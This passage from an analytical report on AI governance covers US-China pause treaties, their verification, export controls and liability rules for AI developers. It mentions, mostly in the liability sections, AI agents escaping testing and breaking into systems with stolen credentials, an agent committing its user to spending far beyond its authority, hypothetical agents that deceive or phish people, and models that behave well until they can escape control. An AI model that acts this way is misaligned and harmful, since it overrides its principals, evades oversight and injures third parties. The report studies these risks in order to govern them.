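The result is particularly sensitive to the risk of a race. If a race carries the 80 percent chance of catastrophe from Gan's simulations, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so at first its threat to restart isn't credible. In that case, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. It also matters whether the danger ends when one country wins. After a 24-month joint pause, the simulated chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if it does and 79 percent if the other country carries on until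 it finishes too.

The direction of the effect is more believable than the date. If chips accumulate while models stand still, each side has less and less time to react, which is easy to miss because the gap between the models doesn't change. A treaty could slow this loss of time by limiting new chips as well as training. Without a measure like this, long pauses look difficult. Gan's test case, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", has the United States and China pausing from 2035 to 2040.

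### What would a treaty contain?

Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty that the United States and China do not trust each other. The two countries would lead an executive council. A technical body would run the inspections, and each country could also gather its own intelligence on the other. The treaty would limit training compute and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

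Governments would have to find the chips that already exist, as in a domestic pause. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, since each country would assume the other was hiding some chips. Inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might report how the chips were being used, so inspectors could visit less often.

The treaty also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. This ban is the most objectionable part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about it. They include it because a single idea can undermine a limit on computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about 7.2, a gain that would ordinarily take roughly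 two years. The treaty allows medium-sized training runs, and inspectors would check that these used only approved methods.

Countries that did not join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. That presumably includes sabotage, and possibly force.

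No government is ready to sign a pause agreement, so countries would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political support grew. Arms control has often developed this way. But during a gradual start, chips would continue to spread and models would continue to improve, and a model that is already dangerous needs far more intrusive inspections.

Under the draft, the United States would also give up its lead, and inspectors could learn company and military secrets. Gan's monitoring cost leaves out this risk to secrets, so the true cost of verification could be much higher than in the model.

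### What can other countries see?

The 1963 test ban is a useful comparison. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect an explosion from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes and the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. Both kept testing underground for more than 25 years. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it didn't stop them from developing new weapons.

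AI has a similar divide between conspicuous and hidden activities.

| Activity | Can outsiders see it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | Largely | Few factories can do it |
| Building a large data centre | Yes | Construction, power use |
| Training a model in a known data centre | Only with access | Inspectors, logs, monitoring of the chips |
| Running small experiments | No | Insiders, intelligence |
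| Inventing a better training method | No | Insiders, or later use on monitored chips |

A treaty modelled on the test ban would cover only the first three rows. It would still need more inspections than the test ban did, because a nuclear explosion can be detected from a distance, while a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering questions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles.

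*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers how inspectors might detect research done in secret. Researchers developed about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret team would eventually want a big cluster. If the big clusters are monitored, inspectors can review the training code there for undeclared methods.

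Scher lists 28 verification mechanisms. Eight target secret projects, twelve apply to known AI organisations, five check what monitored chips are doing, and three try to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher acknowledges that five of the 28, such as public orders from national leaders to obey the treaty, are not verification in the usual sense.

He expects whistleblowers and ordinary spying to work best for detecting secret projects. A treaty could provide payment for informants and asylum for their families. It could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, with no right of refusal. No member has ever used that power, so it may deter less than it seems to.

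For known companies, Scher favors automatic checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules, so inspectors would never see the company's trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all its code and had not fooled the AI. Many of the chip-monitoring tools also need substantial research before anyone could use them.

The longer countries wait to sign a research ban, the harder it will be to verify. Today a secret programme needs people with rare skills. There are probably tens of thousands of them worldwide at most, and intelligence agencies can watch them. Once AI systems do the research, a government will need only chips and a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automation would make them much more useful.

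### How would a pause end?

Finke wants the limits to last for a fixed period while a new organisation writes the conditions for relaxing them. He would then raise the compute limit in steps instead of removing it all at once. This would let countries check each new generation of models and would reduce the jump in capabilities when training resumes.

The conditions are difficult to write. Finke suggests that governments could appoint a council of experts, but they would have to decide what to ask it. The council could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, but governments that were more worried about unemployment or less cautious overall might reject its estimate. Or it could judge whether researchers had solved particular problems, such as building AI with mathematically provable safety guarantees. That is easier to check, but researchers could solve all the chosen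 problems and still miss the real danger.

Scher and colleagues suggest stricter conditions for ending a pause. They would wait until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and broadly agree that their methods work, and until a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. This could take decades, so governments would need a way to leave the pause early.

Finke's proposed treaty would let members withdraw at four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond if a country outside the treaty suddenly started building one. The notice period would be short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements he cites. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Four months' warning would therefore be valuable,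 but a country planning to cheat would not give it.

A treaty with no exit clause might hold countries for longer on paper, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally doesn't let a state leave one. But a government that felt trapped could break the rules. Exit clauses don't prevent disputes either. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has one, yet the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's announced withdrawal.

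### How far ahead is the United States?

Two other estimates of the American lead are close to Amodei's six to twelve months. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven months. The ChinaTalk article also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American ones so closely.

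ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides behind another to save effort (*drafting*). They can train on the answers of American models (*distillation*), copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, or steal secrets. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might stay about the same. Limits on computing or automated research would shrink the American lead but, according to ChinaTalk, probably not eliminate it. If so, the United States could regulate to some extent without an agreement.

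Gan's model partly supports ChinaTalk's argument, because in the model a follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped. But the argument works best for delayed releases, which do not slow the growth of capabilities. It is much weaker for a pause that lasts for years.

American officials may never think their country's lead over China is large enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be before it could do so. Nobody had a clear answer, and they seemed to want as large a lead as possible. Qian argues that many of them mistake China's ambitions and resources for achievements.

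Analysts disagree about whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear set on doing so, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, drew the opposite conclusion from Alibaba's announcement of a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A company's plan is weak evidence of the state's intentions, but an American negotiator could not ignore it.

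### Chips and the talks with Beijing

Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead as large as possible so that it has room to slow down. His September essay therefore also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry condemned the essay, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. From Beijing, the proposal looks like a plan for the United States to slow down only after making sure China cannot catch up.

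Negotiators for the two governments nevertheless discussed AI in September during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that month the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

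Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The dialogue's aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. The leaders therefore discussed AI by the November deadline, but it is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a formal session.

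None of this limits training, but the incident channel is still worth having. An AI agent that escapes in one country could attack computers in the other, and a warning might keep a government from thinking the attack was deliberate. Shared testing practices could also become the first stage of a larger agreement like the one Scher and colleagues have in mind.

Bessent also said after Shenzhen that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. But chip controls give China a reason to agree to a pause only if it believes Washington would ease them in return, rather than keep them whatever happens.

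In Gan's model, the controls could both help and hurt a pause. They slow the follower's own research, which gives the leader longer to respond to cheating. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time, while halving diffusion, for instance through better security at American companies, adds 2.9 months. But if the leader could expect 60 percent of the control after an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. The pause would then hold only until month 2.9, compared with month 18.9 in the main example.

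Export controls also complicate verification. They encourage smuggling, and inspectors would find smuggled chips the hardest to locate. They also give China a reason to make more of its own chips, so an agreement would need access to Chinese factories. Scher and colleagues propose aiming the controls at countries outside their treaty and offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. China would then have a reason to join, but the United States would have to accept Chinese access to computing power that it now tries to withhold.

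## How does liability affect when a developer releases a model?

Liability can affect when a developer releases a model without any agreement between governments. Each developer decides for itself how long to test a model, and the prospect of lawsuits raises the expected cost of rushing the release.

### What an early release costs

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil compares AI developers to drivers. Drivers who have to pay for hitting someone have a reason not to speed or text, and to skip unnecessary trips. Weil wants developers to have the same incentives.

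Suppose a developer has finished a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm. Another month of testing would cut the chance to 0.5 percent but cost $50 million in lost sales. Waiting would lower the expected harm from $200 million to $100 million. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm waits, because it gives up $50 million in sales to avoid $100 million in expected liability. A developer that expects to pay nothing releases the model immediately. If victims could trace the harm to the developer and win in only half of such cases, waiting would save the developer as much as it costs, and the developer would have no reason to prefer either choice.

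Even full liability would delay release here by only a month or two. If each further month of testing halves the remaining risk, the second month saves $50 million, which equals the cost of waiting, and the third saves $25 million, which is less than that cost.

Competition can eliminate even that delay. If a rival is about to release a similar model, waiting a month might cost the developer $150 million in lost customers, so it would release immediately despite being fully liable. Most of that $150 million is not a loss to society, because the customers buy from the rival instead. A developer in a race therefore has a reason to release too early even if it pays for every harm it causes. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) cites a theoretical paper in which Baumann and Heine argue that punitive damages could offset the competitive pressure to launch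 new products too soon.

The calculation also depends on how risky the developer believes the model is. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) argues that liability works well when experts disagree about AI risk, because nobody has to settle the disagreement in advance. Regulators need some consensus before they write a rule, whereas damages are based on actual injuries. That is an advantage, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model before anyone is injured. If it thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent and a month of testing would halve that, the month seems to save only $10 million in expected damages. So liability does the least to slow the developers who are most confident that their models are safe, at least until one of them loses a big case.

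### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence depends on what counts as reasonable care, and the best-known test is the *Hand formula*, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is due when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces a risk, P is the size of the reduction. In the example, B is $50 million and P × L is 0.5 percent of $20 billion, or $100 million, so releasing without the extra month is negligent.

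*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, in which Hand had reasoned similarly. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A developer therefore can't excuse itself by saying that its competitors test just as little.

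The table shows what the developer in the example can expect to pay, including the $50 million cost of waiting. The negligence row assumes that the court applies the formula correctly and charges a careless developer for the whole harm.

| Rule | Release now | Test for another month |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $50 million |
| Strict liability | $200 million | $150 million |
| Strict liability, half the harm recovered | $100 million | $100 million |
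| Negligence | $200 million | $50 million |

Under a negligence rule, the developer has a very strong reason to do the month of testing, because doing so removes all of its liability, but it has no legal reason to do more.

Strict liability also makes a developer pay for the risk that remains after reasonable care. After the extra month of testing, the developer still expects to pay $100 million in damages if it releases the model. If it expects to earn only $80 million from the model, it will shelve the model or keep working until the risk is below 0.4 percent. Under negligence, it would release the model after the month of testing.

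Whether shelving the model is good for society depends on who else would have benefited. Suppose the model would also have been worth $300 million to people who never pay the developer, for instance by helping others find and fix security holes. Strict liability would then block a release worth far more than the expected harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence largely for this reason, since a court can consider those wider benefits when deciding what is reasonable. For the most dangerous models, the argument could easily favor strict liability instead, because the remaining risk could be much larger than any benefit to people who don't pay the developer.

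To decide whether a developer was negligent in not delaying a model, a judge or jury has to work out, perhaps years later, what would have been lost by waiting a month, how likely the disaster looked at the time and what the tests would have found. Weil doubts that courts will go that far. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, he points out, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. He expects them to ask AI companies whether they used well-established safety techniques, not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all. If he is right, negligence liability would encourage standard testing but would rarely penalise a developer for moving to the next model too soon.

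Under strict liability, a court decides only what caused the harm and how large it was. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence. Under negligence, the victims would probably get nothing, because the user had no way of knowing and the victims may be unable to name any precaution the developer should have taken. To solve this problem, Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

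When the problem is a product's design, product liability is mostly closer to negligence than to strict liability. Courts generally weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, as the policy researcher Dean Ball noted when he corrected his own account in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Product liability also generally requires a product that someone has sold or distributed, so it would not cover a model that escapes while the developer is using it internally. Negligence could.

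### Proving who caused the harm

Victims have to prove causation under either rule, which is hard when nobody can look inside an AI system and see why it acted as it did. Abraham and Sharkey call this the black-box problem in *Untangling AI Liability*.

Under negligence, victims must also show that reasonable care would have prevented their injury. In the example, the extra month of testing halves the risk, so there is a 50 percent chance that it would have prevented any particular disaster. American civil courts usually require proof that a claim is *more* likely than not to be true, so a victim with no other evidence would narrowly lose. A developer that expected this would have no reason to wait, and the $200 million in the last row of the table would fall to zero.

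Better evidence would usually have to come from the developer's own records, but Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that only they are in a position to find. The month of testing might produce a report that the model is dangerous, which a plaintiff's lawyer could later read to a jury, so some developers might prefer not to investigate. For this reason Ramakrishnan, though a defender of negligence liability, calls liability without prior regulation "in certain respects perverse."

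Responsibility is also divided among several parties. A developer trains the model, another company (the *deployer*) may build it into a product, and a user gives it instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the agent to arrange access, but not to spend that much. Yao proposes that courts read the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from its instructions.

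If courts hold the user or the deployer liable, the developer has little more reason to delay a release. Liability would affect it only indirectly, if customers demanded a lower price, a safer model or a promise to cover their legal costs. But plaintiffs prefer to sue whoever has the most money, which is often the developer. Ball gives the example of Manus, an agent sold by a Chinese startup and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Anthropic would be by far the easiest target for a lawsuit, even if it had little to do with the harm.

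### When somebody misuses a model

Misuse is the hardest case for any liability rule. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals someone's cryptocurrency. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, though hardly anyone would hold it liable just for releasing a model that teaches well.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that developers should often be protected from lawsuits over misuse. If a fraudster calls thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Ball sees AI as a similarly basic technology, and thinks that holding developers liable for everything people do with it would be like holding them liable for the misuse of intelligence itself. But he acknowledges that phone and electricity companies are also among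 the most heavily regulated businesses in America. Frontier developers would get the protection without comparable regulation unless lawmakers added some. Ball's plan would protect only developers that accept private oversight.

Kierans and colleagues prefer a comparison with nuclear power, where operators who fail to take adequate security measures are liable for harm done by third parties. The comparison fits a developer that leaves its model's weights easy to steal. It fits less well when a model writes an ordinary email for a fraudster, because the developer is then much more like the phone company.

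Liability for carelessness could also change how developers release a model. A developer can first give a model that is very good at hacking to the people who run important networks, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers get access to it. If courts treated this as part of reasonable care, a developer that skipped it would risk paying for damage from the attacks that followed. The public would get the model later, but training would continue.

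Ball accepts liability in one situation, writing in April 2025 that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a testing environment and began defrauding people. The Hugging Face break-in fifteen months later made that situation much less hypothetical. The agents were not trying to get money, but few people on either side of this debate would say that a developer should never pay for harm like that.

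### What happened in other industries

Economists have studied whether liability slows innovation, though mostly in manufacturing and medicine. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Average liability costs raised research spending relative to company size by about 15 percent, while very high costs lowered it. A plausible explanation is that moderate liability makes safer designs worth developing, while extreme liability makes companies give up on risky products. But the study compared different companies at one time, so part of the pattern may exist because companies that do more research also make riskier products.

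The implant study by Galasso and Luo provides better causal evidence, because something outside most companies' control suddenly raised the risk of lawsuits. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt. Patients with its implants sued DuPont, the wealthy company that had supplied the polymer, and suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out the types of implant that had caused the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to patenting for other devices. They estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any gains in safety. Congress exempted the suppliers in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

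DuPont's research on polymers didn't slow down. Frontier developers are in a somewhat similar position because they sell a general-purpose input to thousands of smaller companies, many of which could not pay a large judgment. A developer worried about lawsuits might refuse to serve medical or chemistry startups but keep training more powerful models. Liability would then hold back useful products without slowing frontier development. The comparison is imperfect, though, because implants were a tiny part of DuPont's sales and it could easily give them up.

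*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks applications to the Food and Drug Administration by 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major lawsuit over one of its own products, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. Competitors in that category also applied less often, though their decline was smaller. Applications recovered after the case ended, and neither patenting nor applications in other categories declined. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

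This working paper has not been peer reviewed, but its results suggest that lawsuits mostly redirect innovation and slow it only locally. A frontier developer may find the slowdown harder to contain, because many of its products often use the same model. The slowdown may occur because lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, since the change can look like an admission that the old version was defective. An AI developer that followed this advice might delay a safety fix.

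Software also differs from an implant because the developer can change it after release. Galasso and Luo cite a theoretical model by Chen and Hua in which companies can invest in safety before a sale or fix problems afterwards. As liability rises in that model, companies at first invest *less* before the sale, and they invest more only if it rises further. A developer that can update its AI model overnight might similarly release early and fix problems as complaints arrive. Fixing problems later works for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a model that has already helped someone make a weapon.

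### The case against relying on lawsuits

Ball also criticises the American tort system more broadly, as expensive, unpredictable and prone to make companies too cautious. He estimates that only about half the money paid out reaches victims, compared with about 85 percent in the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. This is a good argument against using lawsuits to compensate people but a weaker one against using them to deter companies, because a developer's decision depends on what it expects to pay, not on who receives the money. If anything, legal fees give it another reason to avoid causing harm.

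Unpredictable courts are a more serious problem. Ball fears that judges and randomly chosen jurors with no expertise in AI would write the first real standards for frontier development, based on whichever cases happened to arise. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he describes a groundskeeper who developed cancer after being soaked in the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, which fell to $21 million on appeal. Ball presents this as a jury overruling scientific agencies, including the World Health Organization, but he doesn't mention that the WHO's own cancer agency had classified Roundup's active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Still, any company would find it hard to plan for an award that shrinks by more than 90 percent.

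This uncertainty can make developers too cautious. Suppose the developer in the example has already done its extra month of testing. Another month would cost a further $50 million but lower the risk only from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, a reduction worth $20 million. Skipping it is reasonable under the Hand formula. But if the developer thinks a jury would probably call it careless after a disaster, its expected damages exceed $50 million, so it waits anyway. Supporters of a pause may welcome that delay, but delaying a model that detects cancer could be a serious loss.

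Ball thinks something like this happened across the American economy after courts expanded liability in the 1960s. Malpractice insurance premiums rose by about 30 percent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, vaccine makers left the market, and towns removed diving boards from their swimming pools. He admits there is mixed evidence on how many lives stricter liability saved, so these examples don't show whether the change was worthwhile.

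Tort scholars have several replies. Weil thinks fears for innovation are overstated, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have very strong reasons to build it even if they must pay for the harm. He compares this to making a steel mill pay for its pollution. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) argues that courts adapted existing tort law to the internet without reinventing it, and that judges and juries can again balance safety against support for a new industry. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly to avoid making developers too cautious, since a careful developer would not have to pay. These replies don't resolve the unpredictability of juries, and negligence depends on juries' judgment more than strict liability does.

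Slow courts also weaken the incentive to wait. If a judgment in an AI case took seven years, the average length of the medical device cases, a company that discounts future costs by 10 percent a year would value $100 million in damages at about $51 million today. In the original example, the extra month of testing would then save the developer only about $1 million more than it cost.

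## Can liability deter harms too large for any developer to pay?

Even a quick and accurate court can collect only the money a company has. A large developer can usually pay for ordinary accidents, but the disasters that most worry supporters of a pause could cause damage exceeding everything the developer owns.

### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. (US agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million, so this equals roughly 385,000 deaths.) The expected harm is $5 billion. If the developer can pay at most $500 billion, its expected liability is $500 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

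A developer that can't pay for all the damage a disaster would cause has too little reason to make the disaster less likely. It also gains nothing by making the disaster smaller, unless the damage falls below what it can pay. If the chance of a disaster were 1 in 1,000, an emergency shutdown system that cut the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save the public $4 billion on average. It would save the company nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

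The $500 billion figure is probably too high. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration document for Anthropic's share sale as showing $131 billion on hand. The sale raised another $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If all of this went to victims, they would get $212 billion, about 4 percent of the harm in the example. The company's market value is much higher, but its shares would probably lose most of their value after such a disaster, and shareholders are not personally liable for a company's debts. Victims might also have to compete with suppliers for the money, since Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of contractual obligations, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

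Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody can sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe could still leave a country without working courts. A developer's expected liability for such outcomes is therefore zero, however likely they are. Its executives presumably don't want to die, but liability law gives them no additional reason to prevent these outcomes.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

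Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk of a disaster they could not pay for, while they are still in business. He would first have courts treat frontier AI development as an *abnormally dangerous activity*, an existing legal category for uncommon activities that put other people at great risk even when done carefully. For example, someone who blasts rock with dynamite is strictly liable if the rubble hits a passer-by.

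Weil's argument is about training and releasing frontier models, and only a few companies train them. A developer could object that AI is not uncommon because hundreds of millions of people use it, but that objection is about using AI rather than training or releasing it.

Strict liability alone doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil adds punitive damages. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates others into taking part, and some become very ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would also make the responsible company pay for the much larger risk it took by using a system that deceives people against its makers' wishes. The case is a *near miss*, a harm that a court can deal with but could easily have been a catastrophe.

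In the earlier example, the developer escapes $4.5 billion of the $5 billion in expected harm. If the same model has a 10 percent chance of causing a near miss, an award of $45 billion recovers the missing amount, since 10 percent of $45 billion is $4.5 billion. If the chance is 1 percent, the award has to be $450 billion, close to everything the developer could pay. More generally, the award is

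A = p(H − W)/q,

where p is the chance of catastrophe, H is the harm it would do, W is the most the developer can pay, and q is the chance of a near miss that leads to an award.

| Chance of a near miss | Award if courts recognise every near miss | Award if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $22.5 billion | $45 billion |
| 10% | $45 billion | $90 billion |
| 1% | $450 billion | $900 billion (more than the developer has) |
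| 0.1% | $4.5 trillion (more than the developer has) | $9 trillion (more than the developer has) |

The developer can pay the award only if recognised near misses are at least (H − W)/W times as common as catastrophes, or nine times as common in this example. Weil similarly argues, using rounder numbers, that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten.

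Extinction is far outside this range. At $13 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion. A developer that could pay at most $500 billion would face the full expected cost only if courts punished more than 200,000 near misses for every extinction.

### Would courts see enough warnings?

Warnings have become fairly common. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU. But Google's incidents happened in May, and it disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. A possible award of $45 billion would give a developer a much stronger reason to keep quiet about such an incident, or to settle with the victim before a court heard the case.

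The most dangerous models might show the fewest warning signs. Weil acknowledges that a model that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Developers could make this worse by training away the misbehaviour people notice without removing its cause, which would reduce the lawsuits they face but not the risk of catastrophe.

Even when a near miss reaches court, someone has to estimate how bad it could have been. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 0.01 percent. If near misses have a 10 percent chance, the right award is $450 billion by the first estimate and $4.5 billion by the second. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better ways to measure these risks, but no court could rely on such methods yet.

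American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If a near miss caused $100 million of harm, a punitive award of nine times that would be $900 million, 2 percent of the $45 billion in the example. Lawmakers could write Weil's formula into a statute, which would at least give developers fair notice, but the courts might still reject an award as large as $45 billion.

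Weil admits that lawsuits cannot address some dangers. A developer that publishes its methods may help a careless rival catch up, but it would not be liable for the rival's accident. A foreign developer may have no assets that a court can seize. If warnings proved rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval for models, as for new drugs.

### Hanson's foom liability

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a related rule in 2023, partly in response to calls for a pause. *Foom* is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that people lose control of it. Hanson has long doubted that this will happen, but he suggested a liability rule for people who worry about it. Developers would be strictly liable for certain harms, and the damages would be

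D = (M + H) · F^N.

H is the actual harm. Lawmakers would choose M, which must be above zero, and F, which must be above one. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the system improved itself, acted as an agent, handled a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had an owner who negligently failed to monitor it, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property.

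Suppose lawmakers set M at $10 million and F at 3, and a system does $20 million of harm. With three of the warning signs, the developer owes the harm plus M, or $30 million, multiplied by 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is $810 million. With six, it owes about $22 billion. In the Hugging Face break-in, a court could plausibly have counted at least three, because the models were acting as agents, OpenAI had not run its monitors on them, and they used stolen credentials.

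This would be easier for a court to apply than Weil's rule. A jury can decide whether a system deceived people without estimating the chance that it would have ended civilisation, and a developer can read the list in advance and try to avoid everything on it. But the result has no fixed relation to the missing $4.5 billion, since F could be 2 or 20. The list is also mainly about loss of control, so a model that helped a terrorist design a virus, as instructed, might show only one or two of the signs.

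*Foom Liability* (2023), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, considers how Hanson's idea would work in practice. Its author at first saw the proposal as almost a total ban on advanced AI, but came to think it modestly better than any pause or ban that was likely to happen. The author argues that companies and insurers would study the dangers more carefully than politicians would, because they would have money at stake. The post proposes that the most ambitious developers worldwide carry insurance for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

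The post's author guesses that liability would provide only a tenth of the ideal incentive, but worries mainly about overconfident developers who would still respond to the cost of medium-sized accidents. Such a developer might see no danger in a model that its insurer thought had a 5 percent chance of starting a minor war. A high premium could then discourage the developer from training a model that might also kill everyone. This works only if the same models and the same carelessness cause both kinds of disaster. The author gives the insurance requirement about a 5 percent chance of producing an important safety benefit, and considers that a lot given how bad the situation looks.

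### What compulsory insurance adds

Insurance gives victims more money to collect and makes the developer pay before any harm happens. Suppose the law requires a developer to carry $100 billion of cover, and its insurer puts the chance of a disaster that large at 0.1 percent a year. The premium will be at least $100 million a year. A developer that puts the chance at 0.001 percent would see an expected cost of only $1 million a year and might ignore the risk, but it would still have to pay the premium.

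Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, considers mandatory insurance especially useful because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. Developers that took the danger seriously would have spent more time and money on safety and fallen behind. He also argues that requiring insurance brings in both careful and reckless developers. If it were voluntary, those that knew they were risky would have the most reason to buy it, and premiums would rise for everyone.

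Insurance can also make developers less careful, a problem known as *moral hazard*. An uninsured company that causes a $10 billion accident loses $10 billion. An insured company may lose very little, so it has less reason to prevent the accident unless its insurer checks what it is doing and charges more for carelessness.

Trout returned to this problem a year later in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which collects cases where insurers reduced harm and cases where they did not. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

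He argues that insurers can do the most good where companies would otherwise take too little care. That happens when companies can't pay for the harm, expect the government to rescue them, are racing their competitors or are overconfident. Companies also tend to take less care to prevent accidents that hurt strangers, who, unlike customers, can't punish them by leaving. The frontier AI industry has several of these problems, especially with catastrophes.

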